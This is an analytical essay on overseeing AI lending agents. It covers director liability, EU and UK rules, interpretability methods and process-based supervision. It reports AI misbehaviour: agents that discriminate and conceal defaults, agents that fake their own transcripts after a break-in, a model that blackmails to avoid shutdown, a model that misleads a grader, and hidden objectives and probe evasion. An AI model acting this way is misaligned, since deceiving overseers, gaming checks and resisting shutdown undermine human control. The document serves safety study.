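*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier to sue directors for failing to monitor their company. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. Its managers reported to the board on operations, and government inspectors visited its factories, but the board had no committee, schedule or regular process for discussing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, so general reports about the business did not show that the directors had tried to monitor food safety.

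In a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that senior officers also owe a duty of oversight, usually within their own area. They must gather information and report serious warning signs to those above them. Shareholders had accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Suppose an analyst at the lender tells the head of lending in the second month that refusals of people who send money abroad look strange, and the head of lending points to the dashboard and does nothing. The McDonald's ruling could apply if the head of lending consciously ignored the warning, but an honest misjudgement would probably not breach the duty.

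The dashboard would help the directors answer a claim that they had no reporting system at all. But Blue Bell's board also received reports. Obeying lending law is as central to a lender as food safety is to an ice cream maker, and the directors could learn almost nothing about it from figures on profit, defaults and complaints. Shareholders could reasonably argue that the directors never tried to monitor the company's most important legal risk.

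The outcome is less clear if the agents add a "fairness score" that no director can interpret. The board would then be monitoring discrimination, at least on paper. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and suitable experts, so they need not be statisticians. But if the score is 0.93 and nobody at the company can say whether that is lawful, the directors have learned nothing from it. Directors who know this and carry on are closer to consciously ignoring the problem than directors who wrongly believe they understand the score, so directors again have a reason not to ask what it means.

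A court might still side with the directors, because the test is mainly whether they tried to set up a reporting system. A better rule would count a dashboard as a reporting system only if someone who does not depend on the AI agents can check its figures and explain them to the board.

### If AI becomes a better checker than people

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects directors' oversight to shrink as AI improves. Fagan argues that once an AI system outperforms human specialists, directors could meet their duty without paying people to verify its work, much as accountants aren't expected to check a calculator's sums by hand. Directors would only have to check that the system still outperformed people, perhaps by confirming that the software was up to date. They may already rely on subordinates when they have good reason to trust them, and Fagan would extend this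 to algorithms. The company would still be liable, because its owners would remain responsible for the AI.

This argument is persuasive for individual decisions, since human review can worsen the results of a system that outperforms the reviewers. But the duty of oversight requires directors to try to find out whether the company is breaking the law, and it has never required them to have every decision checked. A system can predict defaults better than people do and still break the law. The lender's agents improved on their own past record on every measure while they were discriminating.

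The calculator is a poor comparison for the same reason. A sum has one right answer, which anyone can check by hand. Before directors can say that an AI lends better than people do, they have to decide what "better" means. If it includes treating applicants lawfully, someone has to measure whether the AI does so. Confirming that the software is up to date would not show this, since an update could have caused the discrimination.

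Fagan's legal support is also weaker than it looks. Fagan cites *Allis-Chalmers* for the idea that directors may trust their subordinates. In that 1960s case, Delaware's courts excused directors who had missed price-fixing, because nothing had made them suspicious. *Caremark* rejected a broad reading of the case that would have let directors go without a reporting system until they had a reason for suspicion. Fagan may be right that oversight will involve fewer people checking the AI's answers, but directors will still need independent evidence that those answers are lawful.

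### What EU law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice when they behave abnormally, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

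Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and make sure their input data is suitable. According to Reed and colleagues, most of these duties require companies to take care, not to guarantee a result, but a company has an absolute duty to suspend a system once it has reason to think the system may pose a risk. A lender that built its own system on a general model would usually have to comply with both articles.

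Neither article yet applied to the lender in December 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that received final approval in June, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. They will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

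Once the rules apply, the lender's three figures would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because nobody could use them to notice the discrimination. Overseers who can't see a problem have no reason to press a stop button. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to agents, because companies use agents to reduce human involvement. Reed and colleagues worry that compliance will become a formality. For example, a regulator could confirm that the lender had trained its overseers and kept its logs without asking whether those overseers could have found the problem.

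Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Act does not require them to name a senior executive who will be personally accountable for the failure.

### Britain's named managers

Britain's Senior Managers regime for financial companies does require this. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities, which remain even if the manager delegates the work. If the company breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take.

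In 2023 a British regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that had left many customers unable to use their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure the bank tested those assurances properly. A lending executive who relied on the agents' fairness score without having anyone test it could be in a similar position.

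How the regime applies to autonomous AI is not settled. Reed and colleagues report that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, had seemed unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence. But the authority's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in 2026, leaves the question to future reform. The review warns that regulators may struggle to identify who is responsible for an AI's decision, and that the people formally responsible may lack "meaningful human control".

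If the lender were British, the regulator could start with the executive responsible for lending and ask what she had done to detect discrimination. "Nobody understood the agents" would be a poor answer, because she could have compared approval rates between groups without understanding the agents. In the EU, after December 2027, the regulator would be more likely to start with the system and ask whether its overseers had the information, training and authority to find the fault. That inquiry would probably clear the analysts and lead to a fine for the company.

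The British approach gives somebody a strong personal reason to look for problems, but not the means to find them. If the agents became so opaque that no reasonable step would reveal a fault, the regulator would have to either excuse her, which would reopen the responsibility gap, or punish her for a fault she could not reasonably have found, which would make her a crumple zone. The European approach focuses more on the means of finding problems, but leaves the company to ensure that somebody uses them.

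For this harm, the British approach would probably protect applicants better. The lender already had the approval rates in its records, and someone only needed a reason to check them. The European approach would matter more for a fault that comparing results could not reveal, because even a diligent manager would then need tools to examine the agents themselves.

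## Looking inside the model to learn what it is doing

The lender's manager could find the discrimination by comparing approval rates, but some faults do not show in the results until much later. If the agents have started accepting a certain kind of forged payslip, the loans look ordinary until the borrowers stop paying, perhaps after two years. The staff could ask an agent whether a payslip is genuine, but they would have to trust its answer. Interpretability is a set of methods for working out what a model is computing by examining its internal activity. It provides evidence that does not depend on the results or on the model's answers.

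The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the model's account may not be enough. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by a developer of interpretability tools, points out that the outside investigators worked mostly from the agents' written reasoning and messages. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts. METR, which took part in the investigation, found successful small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but could not rule out better fakes it had missed. The investigators could not run the model again to question it, and as far as the published reports show, nobody had examined its internal activity during the incident.

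### A diamond that may not be there

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault to illustrate the underlying problem. An AI system guards a diamond in the vault, and the owner watches through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

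Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge only the video. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond on its pedestal after the real one is gone. The two videos look the same, but the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the second one correctly. Information about the tampering is therefore somewhere inside the predictor, and eliciting latent knowledge means getting the predictor to report it.

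Christiano and colleagues think it would be sensible for the owner to install more cameras. They don't want to rely on this, because a good enough search may find a way around every camera, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against the security system itself is in an unstable position.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" instead proposes training a second part of the system, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using the predictor's internal activity. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, for instance when a weak AI runs the vault and its tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer truthfully in cases nobody can follow.

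Two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in the training cases because the person is right in those cases. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and that is when the owner most needs a correct answer.

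Mistakes in the training data make this worse. Suppose the lender's staff label 5,000 old payslips as genuine or forged by looking at them, and miss 50 forgeries. A reporter whose answers were always true would match 99% of their labels, but one that predicted what the staff would believe could match 100%, so training would favour the second.

Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible way a training method could fail, however unlikely, and reject the method if they find one. Their argument therefore shows that training on human judgements does not guarantee an honest reporter. They do not estimate how likely a real reporter is to become a human simulator. They think it plausible that one would generalise honestly, because the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter might only have to translate it.

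### Probes

At each token it processes, every layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list and gives a score for one property, such as deception. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the activations. The probe learns the weights and the constant b from labelled examples, such as a thousand honest answers and a thousand deceptive ones, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. Having a second language model of similar ability read everything could double that cost, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026).

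Researchers validate a probe on labelled examples that were left out of its training data. A good result shows that the probe can separate those examples, but not which difference between them it relies on. If all the deceptive examples came from role-play, the probe may have learned to detect role-play. Henry mentions a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset in 2021.

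Henry also says his probes detect the presence of a concept, not an intention. At the lender, a probe for fraud might fire when an agent falsifies a record, but also when the agent catches an applicant doing so or reads the company's fraud policy.

A stronger check is to alter the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Henry recounts how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into a harmful action, the model never took that action, but in more than 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. The researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. Some were the difference between the activations for a sentence calling a scenario fictional and those for a sentence calling it real. The researchers then shifted the activations away from those directions while the model worked, a technique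 called steering.

The model mentioned tests less often, and steering with some of the directions made it take the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Steering in random directions had no such effect. Even these rates were no higher than the previous model's, which was about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Still, researchers who looked only at the model's behaviour without steering would have recorded a rate of zero.

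A model can also learn to evade a probe. Bailey and colleagues cut a probe's detection rate for bad cases to zero, though only when they had access to the probe or controlled the model's training. The lender's agents would normally have neither. But a developer could create the same conditions by accident if it penalised a model during training whenever the probe fired. The model might stop misbehaving, or it might misbehave in ways that no longer set off the probe.

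### Features and circuits

A probe answers only the question that somebody thought to train it on. A second group of methods breaks the activity into parts without deciding in advance what to look for. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to write each list of activations as a sum of items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature. Nearly all the a's are zero for any one token, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers, or a language model they use, name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Researchers can also trace which features strengthen or weaken others as the model produces an answer, and draw these influences as a diagram called a circuit.

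A feature's name can mislead. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The second feature turned out to concern the codes that web pages use for colours, and suppressing it changed the model's answer only when the researchers asked for the code for green.

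The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing, when it saw only the passages that activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the tokens each feature promoted and the later features it fed into. The groups were few and deliberately difficult, but a monitor would also have to tell similar features apart.

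In one example, the researchers tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. The model usually refused. Strengthening one of the features led it to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. Those others fed into features about discussing desperation, so an alarm built on one of them could go off during conversations about desperation but not before an act of blackmail.

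Some researchers think the dictionary is unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are understandable. Researchers had concluded otherwise partly because some neurons in an old image model, InceptionV1, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's design and reports that ordinary improvements make 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

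Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata bases this claim on audits the essay calls preliminary, and the essay's only circuit from a model that large is a hand-picked slice. If the claim holds up, researchers could skip training a dictionary, which can miss rare concepts. They would still have to work out how large numbers of understandable neurons combine to produce a decision such as refusing a loan.

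In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons on safety tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A company that tested only the models' answers could easily miss this.

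### Turning activity into text

Reading a list of features still takes skill. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that produces ordinary sentences. It starts from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single list of activations and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the list. Training reduces the difference between the original list h and the reconstruction ĥ:

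error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

This rewards descriptions that preserve information, even if people can't read them. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. The reconstructor recovers about 30–40% of the variation in the activations after this preparation, and 60–80% after the main training.

The method avoids part of the problem with the vault's reporter. Its main training compares each description with the model's activity rather than with a person's judgement, so a verbaliser that described only what a person would believe would score lower whenever the activity contained more than that. But the reconstruction still misses 20–40% of the variation in the activity, and the missing part could include the fact that somebody tampered with the camera.

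Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways. Before Claude Opus 4.6 finished a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activity at the end of the previous line already mentioned rabbits. They replaced the rabbits in the description with mice, turned the edited description back into activations and used the difference to steer the model. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

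The tool also helped to explain a real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples with the question translated into English and the answer left in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a programming shortcut it had been told to avoid, and added a line to its code stating that it had not used it. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model's written output did not mention one.

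Many of the descriptions contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for statements about the text, because they could check those against the text itself. They had to test statements about the model's internal processing indirectly.

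The researchers used this method to look for awareness of being tested. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 counted as aware, both conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

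In the blackmail test, however, the tool detected less awareness than the model openly stated. The 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long and mostly missed the short passage where the model wrote about its suspicion. Even descriptions of tokens right next to that passage did not mention a test. A low reading from this tool is therefore poor evidence that a model does not suspect a test.

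The descriptions are also too long to generate for every action. If the lender sampled 50 tokens from each of its million daily actions, the tool could produce 25 billion tokens of description a day. It makes more sense to use it to investigate cases that something else has already flagged.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could combine such methods to find a deliberately hidden fault. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret objective, and four teams tried to discover it.

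The secret concerned reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training. The researchers invented an academic paper listing 52 biases that all such scorers supposedly shared. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The researchers trained the model on documents about the paper, taught it to act on 47 of the biases, and trained it to hide that it was doing so.

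*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams could test the model's behaviour, use interpretability tools and analyse training data, but not all had the same access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. This limits what the result shows about interpretability, because a team that can search the training data may find documents describing the fault. The lender would rarely have access to the training data of a model it bought from someone else.

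Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the search in 2026 with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. The investigator could talk to the model and use the tool that describes the model's activity in text. With these, it could identify the hidden objective without any training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activity that referred to this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

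The result depended on which layer of the model was read. The output of a tool trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scorers behind them. When the investigator could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented paper, searching alone did well and the new tool added nothing.

*AuditBench* is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Combining two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

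With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, so that the model might reveal things it had learned not to say in conversation. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised success on the easiest quarter of the models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The investigator did slightly worse with these tools on the models with the stronger training against confession, and no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest quarter.

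One reason is that a tool can mislead an investigator. Steering a model toward honesty cut success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. In other runs the tool produced the right evidence, but the investigator failed to use it. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

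Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might use the same evidence well. The new text-producing tool was not tested either, although a related one was. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that faults implanted by brief training may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually. Together, the two studies suggest that internal tools can find things that conversation does not, but that a company should try conversation first and not conclude much from a search that finds nothing.

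### What the laboratories now expect

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a model works, down to every component and connection. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour, to catch it during training or use, and to anticipate how training will shape later models.

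One reason for the change is that reading what models write may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read internal activity directly. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the explanation often depends on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

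Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues described giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where they could measure progress. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models carrying out long tasks with tools.

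Nanda values interpretability as one layer of defence among several, which can miss a lot and still help as long as its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. In a passage quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), he is hopeful that it can show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to find misalignment "tells us little". The lender can therefore justify stopping an agent when a probe fires, but has no reason to cut the number of cases that people read just because no probe has fired.

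OpenAI also uses internal activity as one of several layers in the system that monitors its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as "layer 0", followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Of the researchers described here, Cammarata is the most optimistic about understanding whole networks, but his essay presents this as a working hypothesis, not as a safeguard that a company could use today.

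Most companies that use AI could not run these tools on their own. A probe needs the model's activations. A lender has access to these if it runs a model with published weights, but usually not if it pays for access to a closed one. Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations instead. This might reveal something suspicious in the inputs, but it would be weak evidence about what the closed model did with them.

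### A thousand alarms a day

Suppose the lender does have access, and puts a probe on all 1,000,000 actions its agents take each day. Ten of those actions are seriously bad, each in a different case. The probe catches 99% of bad actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good ones. The expected number of alarms is

0.99 × 10 + 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 9.9 + 1,000 ≈ 1,010

a day, and only about 1% of them are real. A salesman could truthfully call this probe 99.9% accurate, but a probe that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate.

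The twenty employees can read 200 full cases a day. If they pick 200 alarms at random, they will see about two of the day's ten bad actions. If they still recognise half of the bad actions they see, they will catch one a day, compared with one every ten days when they read random cases. But about eight bad actions a day remain among the 810 alarms that nobody opens.

The staff could instead spend nine and a half minutes on every alarm. If they still recognized bad actions at the same rate, they would catch five a day. They would have much less time for each alarm, though knowing which action to look at should help. Only one alarm in a hundred would be real, the proportion at which volunteers in the baggage experiment missed 30% of the tools. The staff would also have no time to read random cases, which might reveal the probe's blind spots.

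A less sensitive probe could work better for the staff. With a higher threshold, the probe might catch only 80% of bad actions but wrongly flag just 0.01% of good ones. The probe would then produce about 108 alarms a day, eight of them real, and the staff could read them all. The lender could instead keep the original threshold and have an AI reviewer check the alarms first, roughly as OpenAI does. The last row of the table assumes that the reviewer passes on 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones to the staff.

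| What the staff read | Alarms reaching them | Bad actions they see | Bad actions they catch | Readings left for random cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random cases, no probe | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 200 |
| 200 of the original alarms | 1,010 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| All alarms at the stricter threshold | 108 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 92 |
| All alarms left after an AI reviewer | 59 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 141 |

Staff catch four times as many bad actions with the stricter probe, even though it misses two a day and the original misses only one every ten days. Their reading time is limited, and with the original probe they spend nearly all of it on false alarms.

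The lender could also hold each flagged action until somebody has looked at it, which matters for actions it cannot undo. This would delay nearly a tenth of the day's applications with the original threshold and about 1% with the stricter one.

The number of alarms helps staff detect a problem only when something goes wrong on a large scale. If false alarms occur independently, the daily total varies by about 30 in either direction by chance, so staff could not tell a day with ten bad actions from a day with none. But if an altered instruction corrupted 1,000 actions in a day, the total would jump to almost 2,000, and staff would know something had happened before opening any cases.

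All these figures assume the lender knows how good its probe is. The lender can estimate the rate of false alarms within days by reading some of the alarms. The 99% is much harder to check, because the staff cannot count the bad actions that neither they nor the probe noticed, and planted cases cover only the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought of.

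## Judging the steps of the work instead of its results

Besides using probes to look for faults in the agents it already has, the lender could look for agents whose work people can judge more easily. So far it has relied mostly on outcome-based oversight, which means judging or training an AI system by its results, such as profit or defaults. Process-based oversight means judging or training the system by the steps it takes, each of which a person can assess.

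A developer can reward good steps while training a model, and a customer can read the steps once the model is in use. The first use can interfere with the second. If a model learns to write reasoning that its trainers like, later readers may learn less from that reasoning about what the model is doing.

### Ought's case for judging steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit that built AI tools for research, set out the argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They point out that people often trust something before seeing it produce results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

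Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to judge AI in the same way, partly because the results of some tasks arrive too late to learn from. They also argue that a system rewarded for results will eventually game the measurements. The lender has both problems, since defaults appear late and its agents could hide them with new loans.

If the lender trained a system purely on profit, the system would take in an application and produce a decision and an interest rate. Training would reinforce whatever behaviour had made money. The system might come to favour borrowers who misunderstand their fees, and no part of it would correspond to a rule that anyone could read and reject.

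The lender could instead divide the decision into steps: confirm the applicant's income, list their debts, calculate what they have left each month, compare that with a written lending rule, and take the interest rate from a table. Staff would show the system what good work looks like at each step and correct it one step at a time. When the refused applicant calls to ask why, the employee could point to the step that decided her case.

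Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most real systems to fall between these two. One of their examples is an AI business adviser. It copies choices that look good to a well-informed person in advance, and uses an opaque prediction of long-term results only to choose among options that the person considers about equally good. The lender could use such a prediction to help choose between two affordable repayment plans, but not to approve an application that failed the affordability step.

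In its essay, Ought concedes that training a whole system on one measure nearly always produces a better score on that measure. In image recognition and language, systems trained as a whole replaced those that researchers had built from separate, understandable parts. One commenter on a forum copy of the essay thought people's limited time might be better spent specifying the desired outcome than designing complicated processes.

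The commenter's suggestion would work for some of the lender's problems, such as the discrimination, which approval rates would have exposed. It would not help with the forged payslips, which no current figure reveals.

### Rewarding correct steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. One version of their language model learned by reinforcement learning. It tried many answers, and training strengthened whatever led to a reward, which was given only for a correct final answer. Another version learned to imitate worked solutions written by people.

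The version trained on answers and the version trained on worked solutions gave wrong final answers about equally often, in 23.5% and 22.3% of cases. But when people checked the solutions with correct final answers, they found faulty reasoning in 19.8% of those from the first version and 11.4% of those from the second.

The best systems in the study also used a reward model, or scorer, trained to predict whether a solution is correct. They cut final-answer errors from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. A scorer trained only on final answers rated individual steps nearly as well as one trained on people's labels for each step, though this may depend on how simple the arithmetic was.

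Bad reasoning that reaches a right answer matters more at a lender than in a quiz. An agent might misread a payslip and approve a loan that the borrower then happens to repay. Outcome-based training would reward the approval, making the agent more likely to misread payslips the same way again.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome-based feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback otherwise. Profit is a fairly reliable measure of good lending, but not a complete one.

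OpenAI tried the method on much harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each step was good, bad or neutral. From these labels they trained a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution:

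score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps rated 0.99 each give a score of about 0.90. If the model rates just one of them 0.3 instead, the score drops to 0.27.

A version of GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Picking the solution rated highest by the scorer trained on step labels gave the right answer to 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison isn't entirely fair, but the scorer trained on step labels also did better in a smaller, better-controlled comparison.

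The lender could afford labels on this scale. Its twenty employees can together read 200 cases a day, or 20,000 logged actions, so labelling 800,000 actions would take all of them 40 working days and cost about $256,000 in pay. A model trained on these labels could score all of the million actions the agents take each day, which the staff could not do themselves. But the model would learn what the staff approve of, including the forged payslips they mistake for genuine ones.

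### Why developers went back to results

Within two years of OpenAI's study, leading developers were getting their largest improvements in reasoning from outcome-based training. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek rewarded its experimental model R1-Zero for correct answers, on problems where a computer could check them, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. During training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

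DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It struggled to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. Labels from another model were not good enough, and labels from people were too slow to produce in bulk. The model in training also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to correct them took more computing and complicated the whole process.

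This is consistent with OpenAI's result. Lightman and colleagues used their scorer to choose among finished solutions, and DeepSeek agreed that such scorers are good at this. Training is a much harder test of a scorer, because the model keeps changing in whatever way raises its score. A scorer with a few rare but large errors could therefore work well for choosing among a thousand solutions but fail when a developer uses it to train a model.

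After outcome-based training, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly reduced performance. Even a mild demand for readable reasoning can therefore make a model perform worse.

DeepSeek's reasons are strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. They apply less well to lending, where nobody can quickly check whether a decision was right. Lenders also defined the steps of a loan decision long ago, because employees had to follow them and regulators had to inspect them. The lender might therefore find process-based training more practical than DeepSeek did.

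### Approval without later results

Scoring each step does not solve the problem if the final result still counts. An agent can learn steps that look good to the scorer and also lead to a high final reward, and it may find a combination that nobody intended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose in *MONA* that the reward for each step leave out later results. *Thoughts on process based supervision*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces the general idea through Ought to Paul Christiano.

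In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, and the other r's are the rewards for later steps. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. An agent trained to maximize this sum learns to give up reward now for more reward later, and to set something up now that will let it cheat later.

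MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the sum with

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be in future, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

The lender's agents might face such a choice with a borrower who is about to default. They can offer a new loan to pay off the old one, which keeps the default out of the figures, or they can agree to a slower repayment plan. The rewards in this table are invented, and γ is 0.9.

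| Action | Reward now | Reward at the next step | Overseer's approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New loan to cover the old one | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9.0 | 1 |
| Slower repayment plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 4 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to hide the default, while MONA teaches it to agree the plan. MONA works here as long as the overseer sees little reason to think the new loan will help, even if they don't recognise it as a trick. But if the overseer mistook the loan for generosity and gave it an approval of 5, MONA would also teach the agent to hide the default. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not prevent cheating that succeeds in a single step.

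### An experiment with loan applications

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a task very similar to the lender's. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, invented applications for a $5,000 loan. The model summarized each application, then accepted or refused it using only the summary. A second copy of Flash took points off any summary that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality.

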